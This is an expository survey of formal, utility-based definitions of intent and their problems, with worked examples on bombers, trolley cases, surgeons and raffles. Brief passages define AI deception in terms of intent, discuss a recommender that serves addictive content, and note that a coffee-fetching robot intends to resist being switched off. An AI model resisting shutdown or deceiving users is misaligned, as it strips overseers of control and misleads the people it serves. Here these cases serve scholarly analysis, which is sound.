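Here $REF(a)$ is the reference set, the set of alternatives compared with the chosen act. The first condition requires that some alternative would be at least as good as the chosen act if the variables in $O'$ were guaranteed to take the values the act would give them. The second requires that guaranteeing only some of the variables in $O'$ would not be enough.

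When Louis wants both people dead and runs a 10% risk of prison, bombing is worth 80. Staying at home is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are. Staying at home is at least as good as bombing only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies. With a 30% risk, guaranteeing either death is enough, and he still intends to affect both. When Louis cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough, so he doesn't intend to affect whether Sibella dies.

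### The verdict on the plane bomber

The plane owner values the payout at 100, the shopping trip at 1 and the deaths at −50, so bombing is worth 50. Shopping is the only alternative, so it makes up the whole reference set. To apply the definition, we calculate what shopping would be worth if we fixed various outcomes at the values they would have under bombing.

| Held as bombing would make it | Value of shopping | At least 50? | Smallest such set? |
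|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No | |
| Payout | 100 + 1 = 101 | Yes | Yes |
| Explosion | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths | −50 + 1 = −49 | No | |
| Payout and deaths | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | Yes | No, the payout is enough |

The owner intends to affect the payout and the explosion but not the deaths. The explosion qualifies because the other equations still hold, so guaranteeing the explosion also guarantees the payout and the deaths. In the last row, guaranteeing the payout and the deaths together would make the owner go shopping, but the set fails the second condition because the deaths contribute nothing to that change. Any other set that contains the deaths and meets the first condition fails in the same way, since it must also contain the payout or the explosion, either of which is enough by itself.

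The result doesn't depend on how much the owner dislikes the deaths. If the deaths have utility $k$, bombing is worth $100 + k$, and shopping with the deaths guaranteed is worth $1 + k$. The difference is always 99, because the deaths occur in both cases.

If the owner welcomes the deaths, $k$ is positive and can affect whether he intends them. Shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 101, which is at least as good as bombing only if $k$ is no more than 1, the value of the shopping trip. An owner who values the deaths at 0.5 therefore does not intend them, which matches the earlier intuition about this variant. An owner who values them at 2 does intend them, because guaranteeing the payout alone no longer makes shopping as good as bombing, and the deaths become part of a smallest set. If $k$ is above 1, the owner would blow up the plane for the deaths alone, even with the money already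 in the bank, so it is reasonable to count them among his reasons.

When outcomes are uncertain, the definition fixes them context by context. Suppose the bomb works only half the time, so bombing is worth 25. If the payout is fixed, the owner who goes shopping gets the money in exactly the contexts where the bomb would have gone off, and shopping is worth 50 + 1 = 51. Shopping is worth 26 if the explosion is fixed instead, and −24 if the deaths are fixed, so the verdicts are unchanged.

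Ashton reaches the same conclusion about the deaths, but lists the payout, the explosion and the bomb's presence on the plane as one set that the owner intends to affect. That set fails the second condition, because any one of the three would be enough to make the owner go shopping. The definition counts each as intended separately. Ashton's footnote allows a reading in which only the payout is intended, but with additive utilities the explosion also counts as intended.

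Ashton also adapts the story of Louis by giving the owner two insurance policies. If each pays 100, bombing is worth 150. Guaranteeing one payout makes shopping worth 101, which is still less than bombing, so the owner intends neither payout by the simple test. Guaranteeing both makes shopping worth 201, which is more than bombing. Since neither guarantee alone is enough to make shopping the better choice, the full definition counts both payouts as intended.

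Checking sets of variables instead of single ones can take a lot of computation, since just twenty variables have more than a million subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. They expect practical cases to be manageable, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. If no relevant set has more than $k$ members, the time grows only as a polynomial of degree $k$ in the number of variables.

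### Compared with what?

The plane owner has only one alternative, so the reference set can only contain that one. With three or more options, someone has to choose which alternatives to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which the obvious choice, every option except the one taken, fails.

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or health clinic he supports at 1. One program would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Either costs him 1 in overhead, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Daniel picks the first program, and it seems clear that he does so for the sake of both the schools and the clinics.

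Suppose the reference set contains both the second program and doing nothing. If Daniel's 5 schools were guaranteed, the second program would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. If his 4 clinics were guaranteed, the best alternative would be worth only 5, and he would stay with the first program. Guaranteeing the schools alone is enough to make him switch, so he intends to affect only the schools. Now suppose the reference set contains only doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed, and 9 with both. Only guaranteeing both reaches the first program's value of 8, so he intends to affect both.

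Doing nothing is not always the right comparison. In the next example, a person can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10, and any rescue costs 1 in effort. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin the rescuer's new shoes, at a cost of 10.5. That rescue is therefore worth 8.5 and saving George is worth 9, so the rescuer saves George. We would like to say that the rescuer intended both to save George and to protect the shoes. But if the reference set contains only doing nothing, protecting the shoes does not count as intended, since they would have been safe anyway. It does count if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were guaranteed to survive, and the rescuer would choose it instead. Even with this reference set, the rescuer does not intend the deaths of Tom and Jim, because guaranteeing their deaths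 would give no reason to choose differently.

The third example shows why the reference set might legitimately vary. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken a different job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, or not worked. The money gives him a utility of 5, his girlfriend's admiration 3 and his parents' pleasure 2, while working lowers his utility by 1. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend when the alternative is not working, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job, since he would have earned the money either way.

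Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies the reference set as an important difference between this definition and its 2015 precursor, which considers every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that the reference set makes the definition ad hoc, and reply that there are principled reasons for restricting it. Long lists of options take a lot of work to check, and people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing or with what others expect of them. The default can't be the only alternative when the agent has chosen it, but the set could also include whatever society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

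This flexibility seems harmless in the example of the two jobs. "Why did you take this job rather than none?" and "Why did you take it rather than the other one?" are different questions, and an honest person would answer them differently. On this view, the reference set is part of the question, and whoever asks about intent should state it. The same holds for someone who picks one of two equally good cafés. The second condition also covers the empty set, so the chosen act has to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set. The customer therefore intends nothing when the alternative is the other café, but intends to get coffee when the alternative is staying at home.

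The shoes example is more troubling because its reference set includes saving Tom and Jim partly because morality seems to require it. If the analyst must first decide which option was the moral one, using the definition to apply the doctrine of double effect may become circular.

One way to avoid this would be to compare the chosen act with each alternative separately, and to count a variable as intended if it meets the definition in at least one comparison. That gives the desired verdicts on both the philanthropist and the rescuer without asking what is moral. But it counts trivial intentions too. If burning down a clinic is one of the alternatives, Daniel would count as supporting his program partly so that no clinic burns down. To exclude such intentions, someone would still have to decide which alternatives are worth considering.

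The list of options also affects whether the agent intended the act itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intended an act if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility. A person having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so the seizure is not intended. For someone acting at gunpoint, the answer depends on whether the model lists refusing as an option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat an example from Donald Davidson the same way. A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. They argue that he did not let go intentionally because he had no alternative at that moment. That verdict seems right, but it depends mostly on the claim that he had no alternative.

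### From a variable to one of its values

So far the definition identifies the variables that the agent intends to affect, but not the values the agent intends them to have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this matters using the example of a patient with malignant lung cancer. The surgeon believes that the only hope is to remove part of the lung, which is dangerous. The surgeon operates, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death, and the surgeon intended to operate but did not intend to kill the patient.

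Suppose the operation cures 30% of such patients and everyone else dies, a cure is worth 100, and the operation itself is worth −1. Operating is then worth 29 and not operating is worth 0. If the patient's fate were fixed as the operation would have made it, not operating would be worth 30. The surgeon therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but this does not establish whether the intended result is life or death.

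The second step of the definition settles this. The agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intends to affect the variable.
2. The agent thinks the act could produce that value.
3. No other value that the act could produce has a higher expected utility.

The surgeon thinks cure and death are both possible, and cure is better, so the surgeon intends the cure. The definition does not require the intended outcome to happen. Ashton points out that this fits a legal system that also punishes failed attempts.

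Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have doubts about the second step when outcomes are uncertain. It seems strange to them to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, and more natural to say that the buyer hopes to win it. They think the same of a surgeon who sees only a 30% chance of complete remission. If we are talking about hopes, they add, it may make sense to include every reasonably good outcome. The ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the surgeon with a remission of ten years.

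Whether the word "intends" fits may not matter much for an account of reasons. A surgeon who puts the chance of a cure at 30% operates in order to cure the patient, just as one who puts it at 90% does, and both would give the same answer if asked why they were operating. "Intends" may sound odd in the 30% case only because it suggests some confidence of success.

The lesser prizes are a bigger problem because, read literally, the definition implies that the ticket buyer intends to win the jackpot but no other prize, even one that would change the buyer's life. Ashton calls the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one "quite extreme" in some situations. Ward and colleagues later built on the first step and replaced the second, partly because an agent can satisfy the second step for an outcome it cannot influence.

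### The 2015 model

The definition grew out of a psychological model of how people judge others. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) represent an agent's situation as an influence diagram, with a node for each variable. Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone at a switch can send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

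The model first finds the agent's best policy, then the "best foreseen outcome", which is the complete course of events with the highest product of utility and probability under that policy. If each life counts as 1, the best policy is to throw the switch, and the best foreseen outcome is that the five live and the one dies. The model then identifies the smallest sets of nodes in that outcome whose removal would change the best policy. Without the nodes for the five people, the agent would leave the switch alone, because departing from the default slightly lowers utility. The agent would still throw the switch if the nodes for the one person were removed, so the agent intends to save the five and only foresees the other death.

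The 2018 definition gives the same result here. It also handles a variant in which the person on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. If every life counts as 1, throwing the switch saves fifteen people and kills one, for a total of 14. Doing nothing is worth 5 if the five are guaranteed to be rescued anyway, 9 if the man is guaranteed to die anyway, and 14 if both are guaranteed. Doing nothing matches throwing the switch only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so an agent who throws the switch intends both to save the five and to kill the man.

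The definitions differ mainly in what they do to a node and which alternatives they count. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix a variable at the value the act would have given it, whereas the 2015 model removes it. Ashton finds "removal" ambiguous and instead requires that the node not take its foreseen value. In the plane case, this means preventing each outcome instead of guaranteeing it. If the insurer were certain not to pay, bombing would be worth −50, and the owner would go shopping. If the bomb were certain not to explode, bombing would be worth 0, and he would again go shopping. If everyone on board were certain to survive, bombing would be worth 100, and he would go ahead. The verdicts match those of the 2018 definition. But Ashton's version checks one node at a time, so in the case with two insurance policies, neither payout counts as intended.

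The 2015 model also covers plans with more than one step. In one example, one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Throwing only the first switch would kill five people to save one, but throwing both would save everyone. The model predicts that an agent who throws the first switch intends to throw the second and to save all six people.

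### How well it fits people's judgements

Observers usually do not know an agent's utilities, so the 2015 model starts with assumptions about what people tend to want and updates them based on what the agent did. It repeatedly draws a possible set of desires at random, works out what an agent with those desires would do, and keeps the draw only if this matches the observed act. The model estimates the probability that the agent intended a death as the proportion of the kept draws in which the agent intended one.

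Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with 100 participants recruited online. The participants read trolley stories in which each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of the man at the switch, giving 11 combinations. In every story reported, the man threw the switch. Participants said whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it "in order to" kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether he seemed to value all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

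In all 11 cases, participants were more likely to think the man acted to save people than to kill people, even though he did both. They most often thought he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, using five adjustable parameters. These included a 5% chance that the man wanted the people on a given track dead and, if he put loved ones first, a weight for his brother equal to that of 30 strangers. A version with only three parameters still reached 0.95. To predict permissibility, the model gave a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. These correlations are impressive, but they concern averages over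 many people, and the parameters were chosen to fit the same data.

The results also bear on Joshua Knobe's finding about the chairman. These participants judged what the man at the switch acted in order to do, not what he did "intentionally", and their answers still varied with how bad the result was. The model reproduces this without assuming that moral disapproval affects judgements of intention. If someone turns a trolley away from one stranger and towards five, wanting the five dead is one of the few reasons that would make sense of the action. The experiment does not rule out an effect of disapproval, because people also disapprove of the actions that call for such an explanation.

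Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), reports three larger studies with 202, 198 and 245 participants. The studies covered 58 dilemmas in total, and he fitted a model with four parameters to the 288 average answers. The first study repeated the brother stories and added cases where the man left the switch alone. Participants were less likely to infer that the man intended to kill when he did nothing than when he threw the switch. The second used the two-switch track and varied the chance that the second switch was broken from 0 to 100%. Participants who thought the man did not mean to kill anyone also tended to think he planned to throw the second switch, as the model predicts. In the third, the man owned the train company and some tracks also held a valuable piece of its equipment, so he might do the right thing for the wrong reason.

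In all of these studies, a death on the tracks is either something the man wants for its own sake or a side effect, never a means of stopping the trolley. The experiments therefore test how well the model infers people's desires more than how it distinguishes means from side effects. For that distinction, the 2015 paper relies on an earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible when the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the other track.

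## Intending an outcome as the reason for a policy

The 2018 definition identifies the variables an agent acts to affect, then assumes that the agent intends the best value each could take. It therefore implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot but no smaller prize. Ward and colleagues drop this assumption and guarantee particular outcomes in their test instead of whole variables. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if it was part of the reason for choosing one policy over another.

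*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses an earlier form of the same idea to define deception. One agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief on the matter, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

### One outcome, then several

The simplest version of the definition covers a single outcome. An agent intends to cause the outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, but he would still have one if only the loss of the car were guaranteed. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

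Whether we guarantee outcomes or variables matters when an action can turn out well or badly. For example, a robotic surgeon removes a brain tumour from a patient who has a small chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery does not make withholding surgery any more attractive. It was aiming at survival, since guaranteeing survival without surgery would remove the reason to operate.

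The test also counts means as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If the result of any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them.

The one-outcome version fails when an agent has several motives, for the same reason the simple test failed for Louis and his two victims. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and values the tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 5. Giving is then worth 4 and keeping the money 0. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 3, so she would still give. The one-outcome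 version therefore implies that she intends none of the benefits.

Ward and colleagues adopt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy, which is to guarantee several outcomes together and use only the smallest sets that are enough. Guaranteeing any two benefits makes keeping the money worth 6, which is more than 4. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The newsletter belongs to no smallest set, because removing it from a set never changes the result.

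In the original story, we know only that Alice would keep her money if giving brought her just one of the benefits. This doesn't show that the one-outcome version fails, because it fails only when the remaining benefits would still justify the gift after one is guaranteed. If the gift cost 7, for example, giving would be worth 2, and guaranteeing any single benefit would make her keep the money.

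### Outcomes in particular settings

An agent can bring about an outcome on one occasion and get the same outcome by luck on another. For example, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals that direct submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. But sometimes the signal is lost and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it heads toward the mines, the spy gets the desired result without having caused it.

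To separate these cases, Ward and colleagues introduce the contextual intervention, which guarantees an outcome in some settings and not in others. (A setting, as before, is an assignment of values to all the background terms.) Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $Y_\pi(e)$ for the value that a variable $Y$ takes under that policy in setting $e$, and $w^Y$ for the chosen set of settings. The intervention replaces the equation for $Y$ with

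$$Y = \begin{cases} Y_\pi(e) & \text{if } e \in w^Y \\ \text{the value given by its usual equation} & \text{if } e \notin w^Y. \end{cases}$$

In the unreliable plane bomb example, a contextual intervention could guarantee the payout in only those settings where the detonator works. The payout would then depend directly on whether the detonator works, whereas in the original model the detonator affects the payout only through the explosion.

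We can now state the full definition. Let $\mathbf{O}$ be one or more variables, and let $REF(\pi)$ be the reference set, which now contains policies instead of acts. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $e$ if:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$, and a set of settings $w^Y$ for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$, such that $e$ belongs to the set of settings for every variable in $\mathbf{O}$.
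2. For some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in $REF(\pi)$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\right]$.
3. No proper subset of $\mathbf{Y}$, or of any of the sets $w^Y$, satisfies that inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy, $\pi$. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ is guaranteed to take the value it would have had under $\pi$, but only in that variable's chosen set of settings. $W$ is the collection of these sets. Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention because the equations and probabilities come from the agent's own model. They also give a behavioural version for observers who cannot see that model.

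The third condition keeps the set of variables as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as Alice's newsletter. It also keeps the sets of settings as small as possible, which excludes lucky successes and unwanted results. Suppose an operation saves three in ten patients who would otherwise die and kills one in ten who would otherwise recover. Guaranteeing the operation's result makes not operating more attractive when the operation saves the patient, less attractive when it kills the patient, and no more or less attractive otherwise. The smallest sets therefore contain only the settings where the operation saves the patient, so the surgeon intends to save lives and does not intend to kill. The definition gives this result without assuming that people intend the best possible outcome.

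The second condition needs only one alternative policy, and the third refers back to the same inequality, so the natural reading is that we compare the agent's policy with one alternative at a time. Like the 2018 definition, this reading handles the philanthropist and the rescuer correctly but allows trivial intentions.

### The recommender and the sleeping user

The main example in Ward and colleagues is a recommender system designed to maximise a user's watch time. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system can tell which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference, and the system gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Showing users what they prefer and showing everyone addictive content are therefore two equally good strategies.

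Suppose the system shows addictive content. If the user were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good, so the system intentionally causes the user to watch. Viewing counts as intended only in comparison with a worse policy, such as always showing comedy. If the alternative is to match the user's preference, the system has no reason to choose either policy over the other, so it intends nothing. If we had to compare the system's policy with all the alternatives at once, including the preference-matching policy in the reference set would mean that the system intended nothing.

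Now suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system an especially high reward. The system cannot influence when this happens. The following table gives example numbers, with utility equal to hours of viewing.

| Setting | Probability | Addictive content | Always comedy | Always drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, prefers comedy | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
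| Asleep, app running | 0.10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected hours | | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Under the 2018 definition, the system intends to affect the hours of viewing, because guaranteeing those hours in every setting would make either alternative worth 1.70. The value it intends is the best one the policy could produce. Addictive content leads to either 1 hour or 8, and 8 is better, so the system intends the 8 hours that it cannot influence rather than the 1 hour that its choice of content secures.

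The 2024 definition reverses both verdicts. Compared with always showing comedy, addictive content gains an hour only when the user is awake and prefers drama. Guaranteeing the hour in that setting raises the value of always showing comedy by 0.45, to 1.70. Guaranteeing the 8 hours in the sleeping setting adds nothing, because a sleeping user "watches" for 8 hours whatever is on the screen. Likewise, comparing the policy with always showing drama picks out the setting where the user is awake and prefers comedy. If both alternatives are in the reference set, the system intentionally causes the hour of viewing whenever the user is awake, but never the 8 hours.

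The objection to the 2018 definition works only when the model treats a sleeping user's viewing as a separate and better value, as in the table. The variable in the original example has just two values, watching and not watching. The 2018 definition then implies that the system intends the user to watch, but it does not single out the sleeping user.

If an agent intends to affect a variable under the 2018 definition, then it also intentionally causes an outcome of that variable in at least one setting under the 2024 definition. The 2018 definition guarantees the variable in every setting. Suppose we remove settings from this guarantee until removing any more would make it insufficient. At least one setting must remain, because otherwise the variable would not have been needed.

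### Intentionally caused outcomes and actual causes

If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues prove this by checking the three conditions of Halpern's definition of causation.

The first condition is that the decision and the outcome both happen, and they do, because the policy and the setting together determine them.

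The second is that the outcome would have been different if the agent had decided otherwise, possibly with some other facts held fixed. The proof holds nothing else fixed and replaces the decision with the one the alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ would have made in the same setting. If the outcome were still the same, guaranteeing it in that setting would have made no difference, so we could have left the setting out, and the set of settings would not have been minimal.

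The third condition is that the cause contains nothing superfluous. The cause here is a single decision, so there is nothing to remove.

Ward and colleagues draw the corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. This is why they say the recommender doesn't intend the sleeping user's viewing.

The argument works when the agent needs only one outcome guaranteed, but it has a gap when several are guaranteed together. For example, a clerk can choose whether to order a printer, which arrives only if ordered. The office passes its audit if its equipment matches its orders, so it passes whether or not the clerk orders the printer. If the clerk values the printer at 10, passing the audit at 10, and doing the paperwork at −1, then ordering is worth 19 and not ordering is worth 10.

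| Guaranteed | Printer | Audit | Value of not ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Passed | 10 |
| The printer | Yes | Failed | 10 |
| Passing the audit | No | Passed | 10 |
| Both | Yes | Passed | 20 |

Guaranteeing the printer alone is not enough, because the office would fail its audit if it had a printer that nobody ordered. Not ordering is at least as good as ordering only if both the printer and a passed audit are guaranteed, so under the definition the clerk intentionally causes both outcomes. But the office would have passed its audit whatever the clerk did, so this is a counterexample to the corollary. It also seems wrong to say that the clerk intentionally causes the office to pass. Passing the audit would be a good reason to order a printer if the clerk could otherwise take one without an order, but the clerk doesn't have that option.

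The theorem still holds if the proof uses the part of Halpern's second condition that it left out. If we hold fixed that the printer arrived but suppose the clerk had not ordered it, the office would have failed its audit, so ordering the printer was an actual cause of passing by Halpern's definition. In general, we can hold the other guaranteed outcomes at their actual values in the given setting, and minimality then implies that the remaining outcome would have been different under the alternative decision. The theorem therefore establishes less than it first appears to, because an actual cause in Halpern's sense need not have made a difference to whether the outcome happened. This does not affect the recommender example, because it involves only one outcome.

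The converse of the theorem is false, as a version of the plane case with an accomplice shows. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the accomplice will plant the bomb if the owner doesn't. The owner plants it and collects the money, but the accomplice had in fact been ready to plant it. The owner's bomb actually caused the payout. But in that setting he would have been paid even if he had gone shopping instead, so guaranteeing the payout there adds nothing. The definition therefore implies, counterintuitively, that he did not intentionally cause the payout.

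### The uncle on the road

The theorem concerns causes in the agent's own model. The definition uses that model to handle the story of Louis, who accidentally runs over his uncle while on his way to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit the story to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1966.

Under both definitions, Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, but for different reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition concerns the act, and running the pedestrian over was not an intended act because Louis thinks it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian is his uncle and would rather not run anyone over. Ward and colleagues define intent in terms of outcomes. In Louis's model, hitting the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle, so by the theorem he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death by hitting the pedestrian. He also did not intentionally cause the pedestrian's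 death, since as far as he knew it would do him no good.

This solution works only if Louis is completely unaware of the possibility. Suppose he knows that his uncle often walks along that road. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his plan will work and a 1% chance that he will hit his uncle by accident on the way. Otherwise the uncle lives. If the death is worth 100 to Louis and the drive doesn't matter to him otherwise, setting out is worth 51 and staying at home is worth 0. Guaranteeing the death only in the settings where the plan works would make staying at home worth 50, which is still less than setting out. Guaranteeing it in the accident settings too would make staying at home worth 51. The smallest sufficient set therefore includes the accident, and if the accident happens, Louis counts as having killed his uncle intentionally.

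Most people would still call the death an accident, even though Louis wanted it. The definition requires that his decision to set out caused the death and that the chance of the death was part of his reason for setting out, but not that the death happened in the way he planned.

Treating the moment when Louis loses control as the relevant decision instead does not help if he could not control the car at that moment, because he then had no alternative and the definition does not apply. The remaining option, including the manner of death in the model, for instance with separate variables for a death at the house and a death on the road, does not help either as long as Louis values both equally and the small chance of an accident is part of what makes the trip worthwhile.

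### Failed attempts

An agent can intend an outcome without achieving it, although "intentionally causes" sounds as if it applies only to agents who succeed. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* requires that a definition of intent not depend on success, and discusses two cases in which an owner plants a bomb to get a payout but the bomb fails to explode. In one, the bomb is unreliable and happens not to go off. In the other, the police have sold the owner a fake that could never have gone off, though the owner believes it might. The verdict on intent in both cases is the same as if the bomb had exploded, because intent depends on the owner's estimates at the time of acting.

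Ward and colleagues maintain that their definition meets this requirement because it uses the agent's model of the world rather than the facts. That explains why it doesn't matter that the bomb was a fake, but the answer is incomplete because the owner's own model includes settings in which the bomb fails. In those settings there is no payout whether he bombs or shops, so he does not intentionally cause one. If we apply the definition to the setting that actually occurred, the payout is not intended in either story.

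The solution is to consider all the settings that the agent thought possible. If the bomb works half the time, guaranteeing the payout in only the settings where it works is enough to make the owner go shopping. He therefore intentionally causes the payout in those settings, and we can say so before anyone knows whether the bomb will explode. We can then say that he acted with the intention of getting the payout if he intentionally causes it in at least one setting he thought possible, which holds even if the bomb was a dud or a fake.

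Ward and colleagues do not state this rule, but they seem to rely on it when they write that the robotic surgeon intended to save a patient who died. The rule also handles the accomplice case, since the owner intentionally causes the payout in the settings where nobody was standing by to replace him. But it requires us to separate two claims that the phrase "intentionally causes" combines, one about what the agent acted for and one about what the agent brought about on a particular occasion. The 2018 notion of intending to bring about an outcome concerns only what the agent acted for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it as prospective, meaning that it does not depend on what later happens.

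### What the definition assumes

Ward and colleagues consider only agents that make a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and leave agents that make several decisions for future work. They argue that choosing a policy also accounts for commitment, because it settles the agent's future decisions. That may be true of a trained system whose policy no longer changes, but it is less true of Louis, who might lose his nerve at his uncle's door. If he reconsiders there, he makes a second decision, and the definition does not cover how that decision relates to his original intention.

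The definition also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. As with the 2018 definition, an agent intends nothing in comparison with an alternative that is at least as good as the chosen policy. This is reasonable for a choice between two equally good cafés, but less so for someone who has concluded that smoking isn't worth it and lights a cigarette anyway. Smoking is worse than not smoking by this person's own standards, so under the definition, the smoker intends nothing in comparison with not smoking. But people who act against their better judgement still act for reasons, and the smoker's reason is the nicotine.

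Requiring the sets of settings to be minimal creates a further difficulty. Suppose a raffle ticket costs 2.5 and gives a 10% chance of a first prize worth 40 and a 10% chance of a second prize worth 20. Buying the ticket is worth 4 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, and not buying it is worth 0. Guaranteeing the first prize in the settings where the ticket would win it makes not buying worth 4, which is more than 3.5. Doing the same for the second prize makes not buying worth only 2. The buyer therefore intends to win the first prize but not the second. This verdict is defensible, since the first prize alone would justify buying the ticket and the second alone would not.

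Adding an unrelated coin toss to the model splits each setting into two, one for heads and one for tails. Suppose the first prize is guaranteed only when the coin lands heads, and the second prize is guaranteed either way. Not buying is then worth 2 + 2 = 4, which is again enough. Leaving out any of these settings reduces that value to 3 or less, so this set is also minimal, and it includes the second prize. The buyer now intends to win either prize, even though the coin has nothing to do with the raffle or with anyone's reasons for buying a ticket.

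## How the choice of variables changes what counts as intended

In the example at the end of the last section, adding an irrelevant coin toss to the model changed which raffle prize counted as intended. The choice of variables matters more when it concerns the harm itself. A definition that works by fixing variables applies only to the variables in the model, and a single event can often be described with one variable or several.

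### The trolley and the loop

Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the trolley problem from an example by Philippa Foot. Many people think a bystander may pull a lever to turn the trolley away from the five people and towards the one man on the side track. Thomson later argued that this would be wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A bystander who turns the trolley to save the five does not intend the man's death under either definition.

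In Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves back and rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so the trolley will stop in time only if it hits the man. Double effect seems to explain why people judge pulling the lever less permissible here, since the bystander needs something to happen to the man. But whether the bystander needs him to die depends on the model.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the loop in two ways. One model has three variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before reaching the five. The hit causes both the death and the stopping. The other model leaves out the hit, and the death causes the trolley to stop. Suppose that each death lowers the bystander's utility by 1 and pulling the lever lowers it by 0.1. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −1.1, and doing nothing has a utility of −5.

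| Held as pulling the lever would make it | Value of doing nothing (hit and death separate) | Value of doing nothing (death only) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| The hit | −1 | No such variable |
| The death | −6 | −1 |
| The stopping | 0 | 0 |

In the three-variable model, the bystander intends to hit the man and to stop the trolley, but not to kill the man. In the two-variable model, the bystander intends the man's death, because guaranteeing it would also stop the trolley. The bystander has the same expectations and preferences in both models.

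Neither model contains an obvious mistake. The finer one reflects the plausible claim that the collision would stop the trolley even if the man survived it. The coarser one omits a variable. That was harmless in the plane model, where we left out whether the bomb was on board, but here it reverses a verdict about intent.

### The closeness problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem for double effect. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes at length Foot's example of a party of cave explorers. A large man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blow him up and then say they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot finds this claim ridiculous. She thinks defenders of double effect should reject it, but will have "considerable difficulty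 in explaining where the line is to be drawn".

Other agents can offer the same excuse. A surgeon who crushes a fetus's skull to save the mother can say that the skull only had to be narrower. Jonathan Bennett's terror bomber says that the civilians only have to seem dead until the war ends. His plan would work just as well if they came back to life afterwards. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) describes the general worry that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever has to intend harm.

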